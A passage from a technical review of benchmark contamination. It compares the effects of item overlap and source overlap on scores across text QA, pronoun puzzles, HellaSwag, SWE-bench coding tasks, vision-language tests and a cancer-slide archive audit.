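| Copying the nearest answer | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

The first column measures item overlap, and simple copying works well there, which shows how little understanding those questions require. The middle column comes closer to measuring source overlap. Training on "Which ship struck the reef at Skarn Point?" might help a model answer "Which wreck led the harbour board to build a lighthouse?", since the answer to both is the Orla. But two questions can share the answer "India" without sharing a source, so the column mixes questions from related and unrelated documents.

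T5 scored 12.8 points higher on questions whose answers had occurred in training than on questions whose answers had not. This gap probably overstates the benefit of exposure, because common answers such as countries and famous people are rarer in the second group. Fusion-in-Decoder had a similar gap of 13.8 points, even though it could use Wikipedia for both groups. If the gap came mainly from facts learned in fine-tuning, it should have been smaller for a model that could look them up. Easier questions in the first group, or a tendency to produce answers seen in training, would explain the similarity better.

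Dividing the test questions by article would have tested source overlap more directly. Lewis and colleagues mention that the Natural Questions team had noticed many Wikipedia titles in both the training and test data, but they did not compare scores on shared and unshared titles.

Developers can easily miss a shared source. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a more recent fine-tuning study, drew a logic test and some of its training data from the same pool of ProofWriter puzzles, which consist of short facts and rules. The developers checked their other sources for overlap but skipped this pool because they assumed it was only for testing. However, 175 of the 450 test items shared a 13-word run with the training data. Removing them changed the scores of differently trained versions of the model by 0.7 to 22.2 points, and the paper interprets this uneven effect as a sign of memorisation.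 Because the flagged puzzles shared wording with the training data, the result concerns item overlap and does not estimate performance on new puzzles from the same pool.

### Pronoun puzzles from Wikipedia

Winograd schemas are puzzles meant to test common sense. In "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", for example, a reader must work out that "he" refers to the son. In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) searched the training data of two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for sentences similar to such puzzles. A match had to contain both of the puzzle's main verb phrases, in the same order and within ten words of each other. The team then ranked the matches with BM25, a formula search engines use to score relevance.

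| Test | BERT, with a match | BERT, without | RoBERTa, with a match | RoBERTa, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd schemas | 79.2% | 69.5% | 91.7% | 85.7% |
| DPR | 86.9% | 83.9% | 94.1% | 91.8% |
| Winogrande | 59.1% | 53.7% | 55.8% | 50.6% |
| KnowRef-60K | 69.6% | 67.4% | 76.1% | 76.8% |

In all three older tests, the models did better on puzzles with a match. Emami and colleagues mark these differences as statistically significant, but the groups are small. BERT's 9.7-point gap on the original schemas comes from comparing 53 puzzles with 220, and RoBERTa's 6-point gap comes from comparing 252 with 21. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, none of the six differences is as large as twice its standard error. The researchers also warn that the matched puzzles may simply be easier.

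KnowRef, an earlier set of over 8,000 pronoun puzzles, is the clearest case of a shared source corpus in this study. Its makers extracted the puzzles from existing text, including Wikipedia, on which both BERT and RoBERTa had trained. Emami and colleagues found that almost every KnowRef puzzle closely resembled a sentence in English Wikipedia. They did not compare accuracy on puzzles with and without this overlap, so their results do not show whether it raises scores.

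Even an exact copy of a puzzle might not help a model solve it, because the copy contains the same ambiguous pronoun. A sentence such as "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy" does indicate which person is heavy. Emami and colleagues use this difference to explain why RoBERTa scored 2.6 points lower on the original schemas with the closest matches, many of which were exact copies, than on the rest. BERT scored 28.9 points higher on those with its closest matches, but there were only six. For a puzzle taken from Wikipedia, the rest of the article may make clear whom the pronoun refers to, so seeing the whole document could help more than seeing only the sentence.

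The team built a replacement, KnowRef-60K, from Reddit comments, which neither BERT nor RoBERTa had been trained on. The comparison in the table uses 3,061 of its 64,301 puzzles. BERT scored 2.2 points higher on puzzles with a match than on puzzles without one, and RoBERTa scored 0.7 points lower. Accidental resemblance to training text made little difference on this test. This result does not show how much Wikipedia exposure helped on the original KnowRef, because the two sets of puzzles also differ in style and difficulty.

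### WikiHow articles and video captions

HellaSwag allows a larger comparison because it combines two sources, WikiHow articles and ActivityNet captions. The correct ending is always the text that followed in the source. A WikiHow page in the training data can therefore contain the answer word for word, without the benchmark's wrong endings.

In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) examined this after their French-English models scored poorly on HellaSwag. Gaperon-Young trained mainly on web pages chosen for the quality of their writing. Pepper trained on more instruction data and some benchmark training sets, and Garlic also trained on benchmark test sets. The team compared these three with five models from other developers, all with roughly one to two billion parameters.

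| Model | ActivityNet | WikiHow | Gap, in points | WikiHow items matched in OLMo-2's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.2% | 77.7% | 14.5 | 79.6% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 59.7% | 72.4% | 12.7 | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.3% | 67.3% | 11.0 | 67.8% |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 53.3% | 62.3% | 9.0 | 64.0% |
| Gaperon-Garlic-1.5B | 51.2% | 54.8% | 3.6 | 56.6% |
| CroissantLLM | 50.7% | 54.9% | 4.2 | 55.8% |
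| Gaperon-Pepper-1.5B | 49.2% | 53.8% | 4.6 | 56.4% |
| Gaperon-Young-1.5B | 48.8% | 53.8% | 5.0 | 55.9% |

Every model did better on WikiHow, so those items are probably easier in general. Comparing OLMo-2-1B with Gaperon-Young by the difference-of-differences method gives

(72.4 − 59.7) − (53.8 − 48.8) = 7.7 points.

This difference is too large to be due to chance. Judging from the overall scores, about a third of the items come from ActivityNet, so on the standard set of 10,042 items the standard error is at most about 1.5 points. The percentage scale alone doesn't explain the difference either. If OLMo-2's odds of a correct answer had exceeded Gaperon-Young's by the same factor on both sources, OLMo-2 would have scored about 64% on WikiHow instead of 72.4%.

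The 7.7 points do not measure source overlap, because nobody counted how many WikiHow pages each model had seen. Gaperon's web data may contain many of them too. Godey and colleagues suspected that the amount of WikiHow text varied between models, but cautioned that stronger models may be genuinely better at WikiHow items. The four best models on ActivityNet also have the four largest gaps, in the same order, which fits this second explanation. A capable model may get more useful context from long, orderly instructions than from a brief video caption.

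Comparing models of similar ability reduces this problem but does not remove it. EuroLLM beat CroissantLLM by only 2.6 points on ActivityNet but by 7.4 on WikiHow. A difference in general ability would have to affect the two sources very unevenly to explain this, so the training data probably matters. EuroLLM may have been trained on more WikiHow pages or on more text in a similar style. The second explanation is plausible because Kim and colleagues found in a retraining experiment that training text with a benchmark's vocabulary raised scores even after they removed copied passages.

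OLMo-2's training data is public, so Godey and colleagues could search it directly for the last sentence of each WikiHow prompt followed by its correct ending. They found a match for 19% of the items, and half of the matched items occurred at least 12 times. OLMo-2 scored 4.3 points higher on matched items than on WikiHow items as a whole, while the other seven models scored 0.5 to 2.6 points higher, or 1.6 on average.

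The other models also score higher on the matched items than on WikiHow overall, which suggests that these items are somewhat easier. Subtracting their lead from OLMo-2's leaves about 2.7 points. Because the WikiHow total includes the matched items, this corresponds to a difference of about 3.3 points between matched and unmatched items. With roughly 1,300 matched items, the standard error is probably between one and two points. The true effect could be larger, because the other models may also have trained on some of these pages. But 3.3 points on 19% of the WikiHow items would add only about 0.6 points to the WikiHow score, far less than the 7.7-point difference between OLMo-2 and Gaperon-Young.

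In a similar search, Godey and colleagues found 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo-2's training data, compared with 1% for the earlier OLMo-1. OLMo-2-7B scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest. Gaperon-Young-8B had the same gap, and EuroLLM-9B had one of 6.4 points. Without these comparison models, OLMo-2-7B's gap would look like contamination. Either the matched questions are easier or all three models had seen them, and the scores don't show which.

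### The novels behind LAMBADA

Godey and colleagues had a similar suspicion about LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a missing word in fiction. They had left a books dataset out of their training data for copyright reasons, while some other open models, such as EuroLLM, had trained on it. They thought this might have inflated those models' LAMBADA scores, but they did not compare scores on seen and unseen books to check. It is also unclear which books they meant, because LAMBADA's passages come from BookCorpus, a collection of novels, while their link leads to a set of public-domain American books.

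GPT-3 provides a more direct comparison. About 43% of LAMBADA's passages matched its training data, and Brown and colleagues judged that much of this was genuine overlap. LAMBADA asks for a word missing from a passage of a novel, so a model trained on the novel has seen the answer, and exposure could help more than on a reading test. Yet GPT-3 scored only 0.9 points higher on matched passages, with a standard error of about one point. Its usual prompt showed the passage with a blank to fill in, which might have made a memorised sentence harder to recall, but the lead was only 1.3 points without the blank.

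T0's developers nevertheless suspected that exposure explained part of GPT-3's advantage on this test. A version of GPT-3 similar in size to T0 had scored 72.5%, while T0 scored 18.7%. T0's score rose to 27.8% when they used the fill-in-the-blank prompt, and to 40.5% when they also used GPT-3's version of the text, which keeps capital letters and normal spacing. These two changes to the test closed about 22 points of the 54-point gap without retraining. Differences in how the two models were built and trained could account for much of the rest, and the small lead on matched passages suggests that familiarity with the novels contributed little.

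## Tests rebuilt from new source material

Once a model's training data covers nearly all of a corpus, benchmarks made from that corpus have too few unseen items for a useful comparison. Researchers can instead write a new test the same way from different source texts. If familiarity with the old source raised scores, models should do worse on the new test. But they may also do worse because the new texts are harder or the new questions differ in some unintended way, so the design must control for both.

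### Fresh articles, news, posts and reviews

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They gave workers nearly the same instructions, interface and pay as the original team had, and matched the original passage lengths. One test set uses 48 Wikipedia articles, drawn at random from the same top 10,000 as SQuAD's but absent from its training and development sets. The others use New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

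The team tested more than 100 models submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each test themselves. The table shows how far average F1 scores fell below those on the original SQuAD.

| New test | Source documents | Questions | Fall for models | Fall for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 48 | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 797 | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
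| Reddit | 1,969 | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 1,909 | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The fresh Wikipedia articles are the most informative control because that test has new articles, questions and workers but the same source corpus. Its fall of 1.5 points measures the effect of rebuilding the test, including the loss of any advantage developers had gained by repeatedly checking their models against the old one. Without this control, the change of workers could explain the larger falls on the other tests. Subtracting 1.5 points from those falls leaves 2.3 for news, 12.5 for Reddit and 15.9 for Amazon, which must come mainly from the texts.

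Even the 1.5 points may be chance. The new Wikipedia test has about 165 questions per article, so a correlation of only 0.01 between scores on questions about the same article would give a design effect of 2.6.

These results concern familiarity with a corpus rather than with particular documents. SQuAD's training questions cover 442 other Wikipedia articles, so a model trained on them has not been trained on questions about the articles behind either Wikipedia test. If its pre-training data included Wikipedia, they probably included both sets of test articles. The small drop on news suggests that scores fall only slightly when the test moves from Wikipedia to other edited prose.

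Humans lost only about 3 points on the Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, roughly as much as on the fresh Wikipedia articles, so these texts do not seem much harder to read. Miller and colleagues also compared the tests by answer type, sentence structure and, in hand-checked samples of 192 questions, the reasoning required. About a fifth of the Reddit and Amazon questions needed world knowledge to connect their wording with the passage, compared with 8.3% in SQuAD. However, when the team adjusted for these differences, the differences explained little of the fall in the models' scores.

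The new texts could still be harder despite the human scores, because people have read plenty of online posts and reviews, while the models had learned the task only from Wikipedia. A model trained on questions about reviews would make a better comparison. If its score fell as much on Wikipedia as the SQuAD models' scores fell on reviews, the cause would probably be the change of source rather than the difficulty of reviews.

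The MRQA 2019 shared task, a reading comprehension competition, used a wider range of sources but with less control. The organisers converted 18 datasets to one format (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019). Ten teams trained systems on six of the datasets and competed on the other 12, whose sources included textbooks, school exams, film plots and lecture transcripts. The winning system scored 84.1 F1 on development questions from the six training datasets and 72.5 on the 12 new datasets. The organisers' BERT-Large model scored 76.3 and 61.8.

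These gaps of 11.6 and 14.5 points cannot be attributed to the source texts, because the datasets also differ in who wrote the questions and whether those writers had seen the passage. Miller and colleagues note that even human scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, another of the six training datasets.

The competition also showed no clear advantage for Wikipedia, which supplied the text for three of the training datasets and four of the test datasets. The winning system averaged 73.4 on those four test datasets, 68.2 on four educational datasets and 76.1 on the remaining four. Among the Wikipedia datasets, it scored 61.5 on DROP, which requires arithmetic and counting, and 89.0 on a set of template questions about single facts. Differences this large between types of question would hide a modest source effect.

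### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

GitHub users regularly post new issues in both old and new repositories. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) used these issues to separate two things a model might have learned. The model might remember a particular SWE-bench issue and its fix (item overlap), or it might know the repository in general, such as where the web framework Django keeps its database code (source overlap).

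The researchers gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a repository and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files. Each model had to name a file that needed changing, and its answer was correct if the real fix had changed that file. SWE-bench Verified's repositories contain 764 Python files on average, so a random guess would almost never be correct. Because some issues reveal the file, the researchers also scored the models on issues whose text contains no file path or import statement. The table shows the average scores of the ten models.

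| Issues | Number | Correct, all issues | Correct, no path in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench issues | 200 | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Recent issues, same repositories | 217 | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other popular Python repositories | 245 | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Eleven C# repositories | 75 | 25.1% | 12.1% |

The best model, OpenAI's o3, reached 76% on SWE-bench Verified. In their abstract, Liang and colleagues report a top score of 53% on other repositories, but their chart shows 56% for one model on the seven Python repositories. They conclude that models have memorized individual issues and are also biased toward the SWE-bench repositories.

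The averages support only the first conclusion. Accuracy drops by 17 points between SWE-bench Verified and recent issues from the same repositories, but moving to other popular Python repositories changes it by less than half a point. Liang and colleagues report a range of 50% to 68% for the recent issues in their text, but 43% to 59% in their chart. The higher range would allow for a repository effect. The chart is more likely to be right, because o3 named the right file for only 50% of the 160 recent issues without a path, and even a perfect score on the other 57 would have given it 63% overall.

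A second task gave a similar pattern. Eight models had to rewrite functions that the team had deleted from a file. On average, 16.8% of the five-token runs in their output matched the real fix on SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 9.9% on recent issues from the same repositories and 8.1% on issues from the seven other repositories.

Knowing a repository may still help models, despite the lack of a gap between repositories. The seven others include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which the team chose because models had probably trained on them too. In both groups, models found the right file for over a third of the issues that gave no path, which would be hard without some knowledge of the repository. The C# repositories may have been less familiar, and they are similar to SWE-bench's in size and issue length. But C# programmers organise and name files differently, and 75 issues is a small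 sample.

Memorization may not explain all of the drop on recent issues either. OpenAI selected the issues in SWE-bench Verified partly for their clear descriptions, so recent issues may be described less clearly. A repository's files may also have moved since a model was trained.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* provides more direct evidence that models remember specific SWE-bench issues. Experts gave models a task's identifier and a few parts of its description, then looked for correct details that the prompt had not revealed. They found clear evidence of recall for over 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in every model tested. This share probably includes cases where a model only named an affected file or function, which general knowledge of the repository could explain. For over 18% of tasks, models recalled part of the fix or its tests, which is firmer evidence of item overlap.

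OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also recalled benchmark tasks. Given only the identifier of a Django task, Gemini reproduced details of the task's description and the exact line changed by the fix. Because models have memorized so many individual issues, scoring higher on SWE-bench than on tasks from other repositories is weak evidence that familiarity with the repositories themselves improves performance.

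In at least one case, though, the useful knowledge seems to have come from the source. The hidden tests for another Django task depend on a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue does not require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django added this parameter around version 4.1, and OpenAI traces that knowledge to Django's release notes.

### New questions about familiar repositories

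In *SWE-QA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) created new questions to avoid the problem of remembered issues. For each of 15 repositories, their test has 48 questions, such as where the code implements a feature or why it delays a calculation. Twelve of the repositories come from SWE-bench and three from SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark that its makers keep updating with new issues. Six models explored the code as agents, and another model marked their answers out of 100. The six models averaged 68.59 on the SWE-bench repositories and 64.98 on the other three.

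Peng and colleagues suggest that the gap of 3.61 points may reflect less leakage from the three newer sources. But average scores on the 12 SWE-bench repositories ranged from 62.01 for pylint to 75.42 for flask. This variation gives the gap a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The team also based its question templates on issues from those 12 repositories, which may have made the questions suit them better.

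Because the models could read the code, remembering it could give them only limited help. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-QA-Bench*, therefore tested four models under three conditions: without the repository, with its code but no documentation, and with everything. For the second condition, a program deleted manuals, comments and the descriptions that programmers write inside functions. One set of questions could be answered from the code, and the other relied on documentation. A judge model rated each answer for accuracy, completeness and specificity, giving a score between 0 and 1.

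| Questions | No repository | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528 answerable from code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
| 100 that rely on documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

The scores without a repository suggest that the models had learned a good deal about these projects in training. The models did better on the questions about documentation, perhaps because manuals are easier to remember than details of code, though the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty.

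However, memory may not account for all of the 0.500 score. A model can earn partial credit with a plausible answer based on general knowledge of Python, and can gain points for specificity by naming files and functions. All ten repositories come from SWE-bench, so the study can't measure how much a model would score by guessing about an unfamiliar repository. If that score were 0.4, memory would account for only 0.1.

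Memory seems to matter little once a model can read the code. On the questions answerable from code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lowest without the repository, at 0.442, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.560. With it, they scored 0.892 and 0.891. This is consistent with the small effects on reading tests that supply their passages, although the scores could also reflect differences in the two models' skill.

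Memorization may also make documentation look less useful than it is, because a model that has memorized Django's manual loses less performance when the manual is missing. Zhang and colleagues measured a gain of 0.071 from restoring the documentation, and the gain could be larger for an unfamiliar project.

### Keeping whole repositories out of training

Some makers of training data avoid source overlap by excluding every repository in the benchmark. For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) took their tasks from 11 repositories outside SWE-bench. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on records of 491 successful repairs, and its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

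In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to a much larger pool. They started with 3,971 repositories, none of them in SWE-bench, and ran the tests before and after each of 102,582 code changes. They kept 2,308 changes that made more tests pass without breaking others.

This rule is stricter than separating datasets by name or searching for shared 13-word sequences. SWE-Gym's 13.6-point gain therefore cannot come from tuning on the benchmark's own repositories, and probably comes from practice at repairing code.

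But the rule cannot remove what a model learned in pre-training. Both projects started from Qwen2.5-Coder, whose pre-training data probably included public code from the SWE-bench repositories. Training on repairs in other repositories could help such a model use what it had learned about Django, much as training on questions about other films helped Llama 2 answer questions about films covered in its earlier training text. A good score after this kind of tuning therefore does not prove skill with unfamiliar code.

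Neither project trained a second model on the excluded repositories, so neither measured how much difference the exclusion made. SWE-smith's SymPy experiment came closest to that comparison, but it used only 22 test issues.

### When the new source is harder

Pan and colleagues found that models consistently scored lower on SWE-Gym's tasks than on SWE-bench. They suggest that models and the software around them may be overfitted to SWE-bench, but also that SWE-Gym includes more complex repositories. Its tasks appear harder, since the average reference fix changes 69.8 lines in 2.5 files, compared with 32.8 lines in 1.7 files for SWE-bench.

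A new test can also contain more faulty tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a less contaminated alternative to SWE-bench Verified. After a later audit, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Some tasks accept incomplete solutions. Others reject correct ones, which would lower scores even if familiarity with the source made no difference.

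The old benchmark has similar faults. OpenAI found material problems in 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had often failed. If a faulty test requires an unstated detail such as "edit_only", a model that remembers the repository can pass where an equally skilled model without that knowledge would fail.

Matching repositories by size and issues by length removes some differences in difficulty, but it does not account for confusing code or poor documentation. Having programmers attempt both sets of tasks would help, as human scores did for the rebuilt SQuAD tests, but none of these code comparisons includes a human baseline.

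*Schrödinger's Code Repository* offers another control by disguising a repository instead of replacing it. Its software consistently renames the files, classes and functions that the model sees, while the original program still runs underneath. For instance, Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". The software also rewords the issue, reorders parts of the code and rewrites the code near the fault without changing what it does.

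On SWE-bench Verified, the full disguise lowered four models' success rates by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming alone lowered the rates of three of them by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue made a difference of at most 2 points. The models seem to have relied more on familiar names in the code than on the wording of the issues.

Disguising a repository might make the work harder whether or not a model already knew the original. To check, the researchers applied the disguise to 110 issues created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, its rate had fallen from 46.8% to 35.6% with the disguise.

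This supports the familiarity explanation, but the check is not very sensitive. If the disguise had reduced the odds of success by the same factor on the new issues, the model would have solved about 13 instead of 19. With only 110 issues, random variation could hide a loss of that size.

The disguise also lowered scores on 144 SWE-QA questions about the three repositories from SWE-bench-Live, by 4.64 points out of 100 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.55 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Remembered SWE-bench issues cannot explain GPT-5.4-mini's loss. The model may have known these public projects from training, or the new names may have described the code less well. Disguising a private repository that the model had never trained on would help distinguish these explanations, because any loss there could not come from familiarity.

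## Image benchmarks built from shared archives

Shared sources are easier to trace in image benchmarks than in text ones, because a photograph or a scanned slide is a single file and often has a catalogue number. Researchers have therefore counted overlap in detail, but they have done much less to measure its effect on scores.

### One photograph, several questions

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers usually build one by using a small network to connect an existing vision encoder, which turns an image into a set of numbers, to an existing language model. They often train this connector on captioned images first, then tune it together with the language model on images paired with questions and answers. Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cambrian-1* that such pairs rarely occur naturally on the internet, so developers convert existing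 question-answering datasets into tuning data.

Some image datasets include many questions about each image. VQAv2, for example, has 443,757 training questions about 82,772 images (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024, *Building and better understanding vision-language models*). Its photographs come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with human-written captions. Several benchmarks also use images from COCO, so the same photograph of a lighthouse could appear in tuning data with the question "What is the tower made of?" and in a test with the question "How many boats are in the water?"

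The model is given the photograph during the test, much as a reading test supplies its passage, so memory should add little. It could still help if the tuning data included a caption that gave the answer, for example by mentioning two boats when the question asks how many there are. When developers leave the vision encoder unchanged during tuning, as many do, the connector and the language model must store anything the model learns about a particular picture.

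### Shared images in common test sets

Tong and colleagues built Cambrian-10M, a set of about 10 million tuning examples from public sources. To find test images in it, they computed a short code, or hash, from each image and looked for matching codes. They also searched LLaVA-665k, a smaller tuning set that many developers use. The table shows seven of the 15 test sets they checked.

| Test set | Images | Also in Cambrian-10M | Also in LLaVA-665k |
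|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 2,017 | 62.6% | 0% |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 3,088 | 47.2% | 0% |
| CV-Bench | 2,638 | 28.7% | 12.7% |
| ChartQA | 2,500 | 26.8% | 0% |
| MathVista | 1,000 | 25.9% | 1.5% |
| MMBench | 4,377 | 25.6% | 12.2% |
| SEED | 17,990 | 0.1% | 0% |
| All 15 test sets | 49,535 | 14.6% | 2.1% |

Tong and colleagues built CV-Bench partly from COCO photographs. They consider overlap between training and test images inevitable, because many test sets reuse images from standard collections. They argue that training on a test image is not the same as training on the test if the accompanying question is different. They also call for research on whether exposure to the image alone affects scores.

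This argument depends on the questions being different, which a search for matching images cannot establish. MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, has some questions that closely match training examples. Laurençon and colleagues found that at least 6.6% of its questions use images from the training sets of datasets that developers often include in tuning. About a third of these (2.2% of all questions) also had item overlap, with both the image and the question identical or very similar to a training example. The 6.6% figure is much lower than the 25.9% for Cambrian-10M, probably because they searched different training data.

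ScienceQA and AI2D share the most images with training data, but seeing the questions in training probably helps a model more than seeing the images. Tong and colleagues tested 23 models with and without the images, and the average score on each test changed by less than 5 points. A model that hardly needs a diagram cannot gain much from remembering it, but it could gain from a training question that states a fact about the diagram.

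Tuning data that shares sources with MathVista can also familiarise a model with the benchmark's tasks. At least 6.1% of MathVista's questions ask for the age gap between two people in a picture. To answer, a model usually has to recognise both people and know when they were born. KVQA, another question-answering dataset, contains many questions of this kind, so Laurençon and colleagues expect models tuned on it to have an advantage. They advise developers to exclude the images in their chosen benchmarks from tuning data. Even then, a model could practise the age question on pictures of other people.

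Practice with the answer format can also affect scores. On VQAv2, which usually expects answers of one or two words, GPT-4V scored 77.2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra 77.8. Moondream2, with only 1.9 billion parameters, scored 79.4 after tuning on data that included some VQAv2 questions. Laurençon and colleagues attribute such results to the format. However, VQAv2's training and test questions both use COCO photographs, so the shared source may also have helped.

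### Captions for seen and unseen photographs

Research on brain scans provides a direct comparison of seen and unseen images. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, people looked at cropped COCO photographs while a scanner recorded their brain activity. In *MindVLM*, Yin, Wang and Ding (2026) used these recordings to select the parts of each photograph that a person's brain seemed to respond to. They then had the vision-language model LLaVA write a caption from those parts alone. For comparison, they gave the same model the whole photograph.

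The test photographs and much of LLaVA's tuning data come from COCO, so the team checked for overlap by catalogue number. The tuning data included 232 of the 1,000 test photographs. The table gives the difference between scores on those 232 photographs and on the other 768, with 95% confidence intervals. Like BLEU and ROUGE, CIDEr compares a caption's wording with that of captions written by people, but it gives extra weight to distinctive words.

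| Measure | LLaVA, seen minus unseen | MindVLM, seen minus unseen |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | −14.9 (−23.2 to −6.2) | −20.8 (−27.5 to −13.9) |
| ROUGE | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) | −3.8 (−5.4 to −2.1) |
| BLEU, single words | −1.8 (−4.3 to +0.6) | −4.2 (−6.2 to −2.2) |
| BLEU, runs of up to four words | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.2) | −1.6 (−3.6 to +0.6) |

Both systems did worse on the photographs LLaVA had seen. If LLaVA had memorised COCO captions, it should have done better on those photographs, especially on the measure that rewards four-word runs. Yin and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of a benefit from memorisation. They do not interpret the negative gap as harm from exposure, because the seen photographs were probably harder. LLaVA's tuning images came from scenes with many labelled objects, which are harder to describe and more likely to lose an object when cropped.

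The same difference in difficulty could hide a benefit from exposure. If the seen photographs would have scored 20 CIDEr points below the unseen ones without exposure, LLaVA's gap of −14.9 would mean exposure had added about 5 points. Comparing LLaVA with MindVLM cannot show whether this happened, because both use the same tuned model. The team would need scores on the same 1,000 photographs from a model that had not trained on COCO.

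In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) found the opposite pattern in image classification. They tested OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into categories. The model correctly classified 67.7% of the 2,281 photographs that had a near-identical copy in its training data, compared with 54.8% of a random sample of the same size. The 12.9-point gap has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a web caption often names the object in the picture, so the training data may have contained the answer as well as the image.

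The photographs with copies may also have been easier. Accuracy was 60.2% on the 271 photographs with an exact copy, lower than on those with a near-identical copy. If memory were the only cause, accuracy should have been higher on the photographs with exact copies. A plausible explanation is that objects with many near-identical photographs on the web, such as common products, are easier to recognise.

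Ramos and colleagues also studied classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels. One classifier scored 96% on test photographs that had a near-identical training copy with the same label, and 31% when the copy had a different label. It seems to have repeated the label it had learned. Some of these photographs may show two objects, which would make it hard for any model to guess the expected label. In instruction tuning, a second question about the same photograph need not contradict the first, so this result does not imply that different questions would lower a score.

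### Patients and hospitals in a cancer archive

The most detailed audit of shared image sources concerns cancer diagnosis. Pathologists examine thin slices of stained tissue on slides, which many laboratories now scan at high resolution. Developers have trained vision-language models to answer questions about these scans. Zhang, Kang and colleagues traced the slides behind eight tuning sets and four benchmarks in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026).

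All four tests and the main tuning sets draw on one archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which has over 20,000 slides from more than 140 institutions. According to Zhang and colleagues, no other public archive combines diagnostic-quality slides, written reports and permission to redistribute them.

The training and test data for SlideChat, one of the models in the audit, both come from the archive. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SlideChat*, had GPT-4 rewrite pathology reports as captions and questions, producing 175,753 training questions about 4,181 slides, an average of 42 per slide. Their benchmark, SlideBench, has 7,827 questions about another 734 TCGA slides. They removed questions that several language models could answer without the image, and five pathologists reviewed the rest.

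Chen and colleagues put every patient report that covered several slides into the training set, which helped keep patients from appearing in both the training and test sets. But WSI-Bench, another tuning set, has its own questions about many of the same patients. If a report describes a tumour as poorly differentiated, both datasets can include questions about that finding in different words.

Each TCGA slide has a barcode that identifies the hospital, the patient and the slide. Zhang and colleagues used the barcodes to measure overlap at two levels:

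patient overlap = |C_test ∩ C_train| / |C_test|

hospital overlap = |T_test ∩ T_train| / |T_test|

Here C is the set of patients in a dataset and T is the set of hospitals that supplied the tissue. The first formula gives the share of test patients who also appear in training, and the second gives the share of test hospitals that do. Hospital overlap ignores how many patients each hospital contributed. Suppose a test set has 91 patients from one hospital that appears in the training data and one patient from each of nine hospitals that don't. Hospital overlap is 10%, although 91% of the test patients come from a hospital in the training data.

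The table gives patient overlap for WSI-Bench and for PathGen-1.6M, a set of small images cut from slides and paired with text.

| Test | Patients also in WSI-Bench's training set | Patients also in PathGen-1.6M |
|---|---|---|
| SlideBench questions | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| SlideBench captions | 90.2% | 94.1% |
| WSI-VQA | 100% | 90.7% |
| WSI-Bench's own test | 83.1% | 70.8% |

The audit's headline range of 92.3% to 100% is the overlap between WSI-Bench's training set and the two question-answering tests from other teams. WSI-Bench's own training and test sets also share most of their patients. *SlideChat*'s developers had noticed a similar problem with WSI-VQA and reported a score on a filtered version, but later developers used the full test. *MLLM-HWSI* (2026), which presents a model tuned on WSI-Bench, lists WSI-VQA as an external dataset, although every patient in the test also appears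 in WSI-Bench's training set.

Training and test sets that share no patients can still share hospitals. WSI-VQA's own training and test sets have no patients in common, but every hospital in the test set also appears in the training set. The tuning set SlideInstruction++ has no patient overlap with the SlideBench questions but 85.5% hospital overlap. Another version, SlideInstruction+, reduces the hospital overlap to 11.0%, so two sets drawn from TCGA can come from largely different hospitals. But Zhang and colleagues argue that a TCGA test cannot avoid the hospitals in every major tuning set at once.

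These counts are minimums, because the method misses slides that have lost their barcodes. They also cover only instruction tuning. Developers often do not disclose the images used to train vision encoders, so a model whose tuning data shares no patients with a test may still use an encoder trained on images from the test's patients.

### Does patient overlap raise scores?

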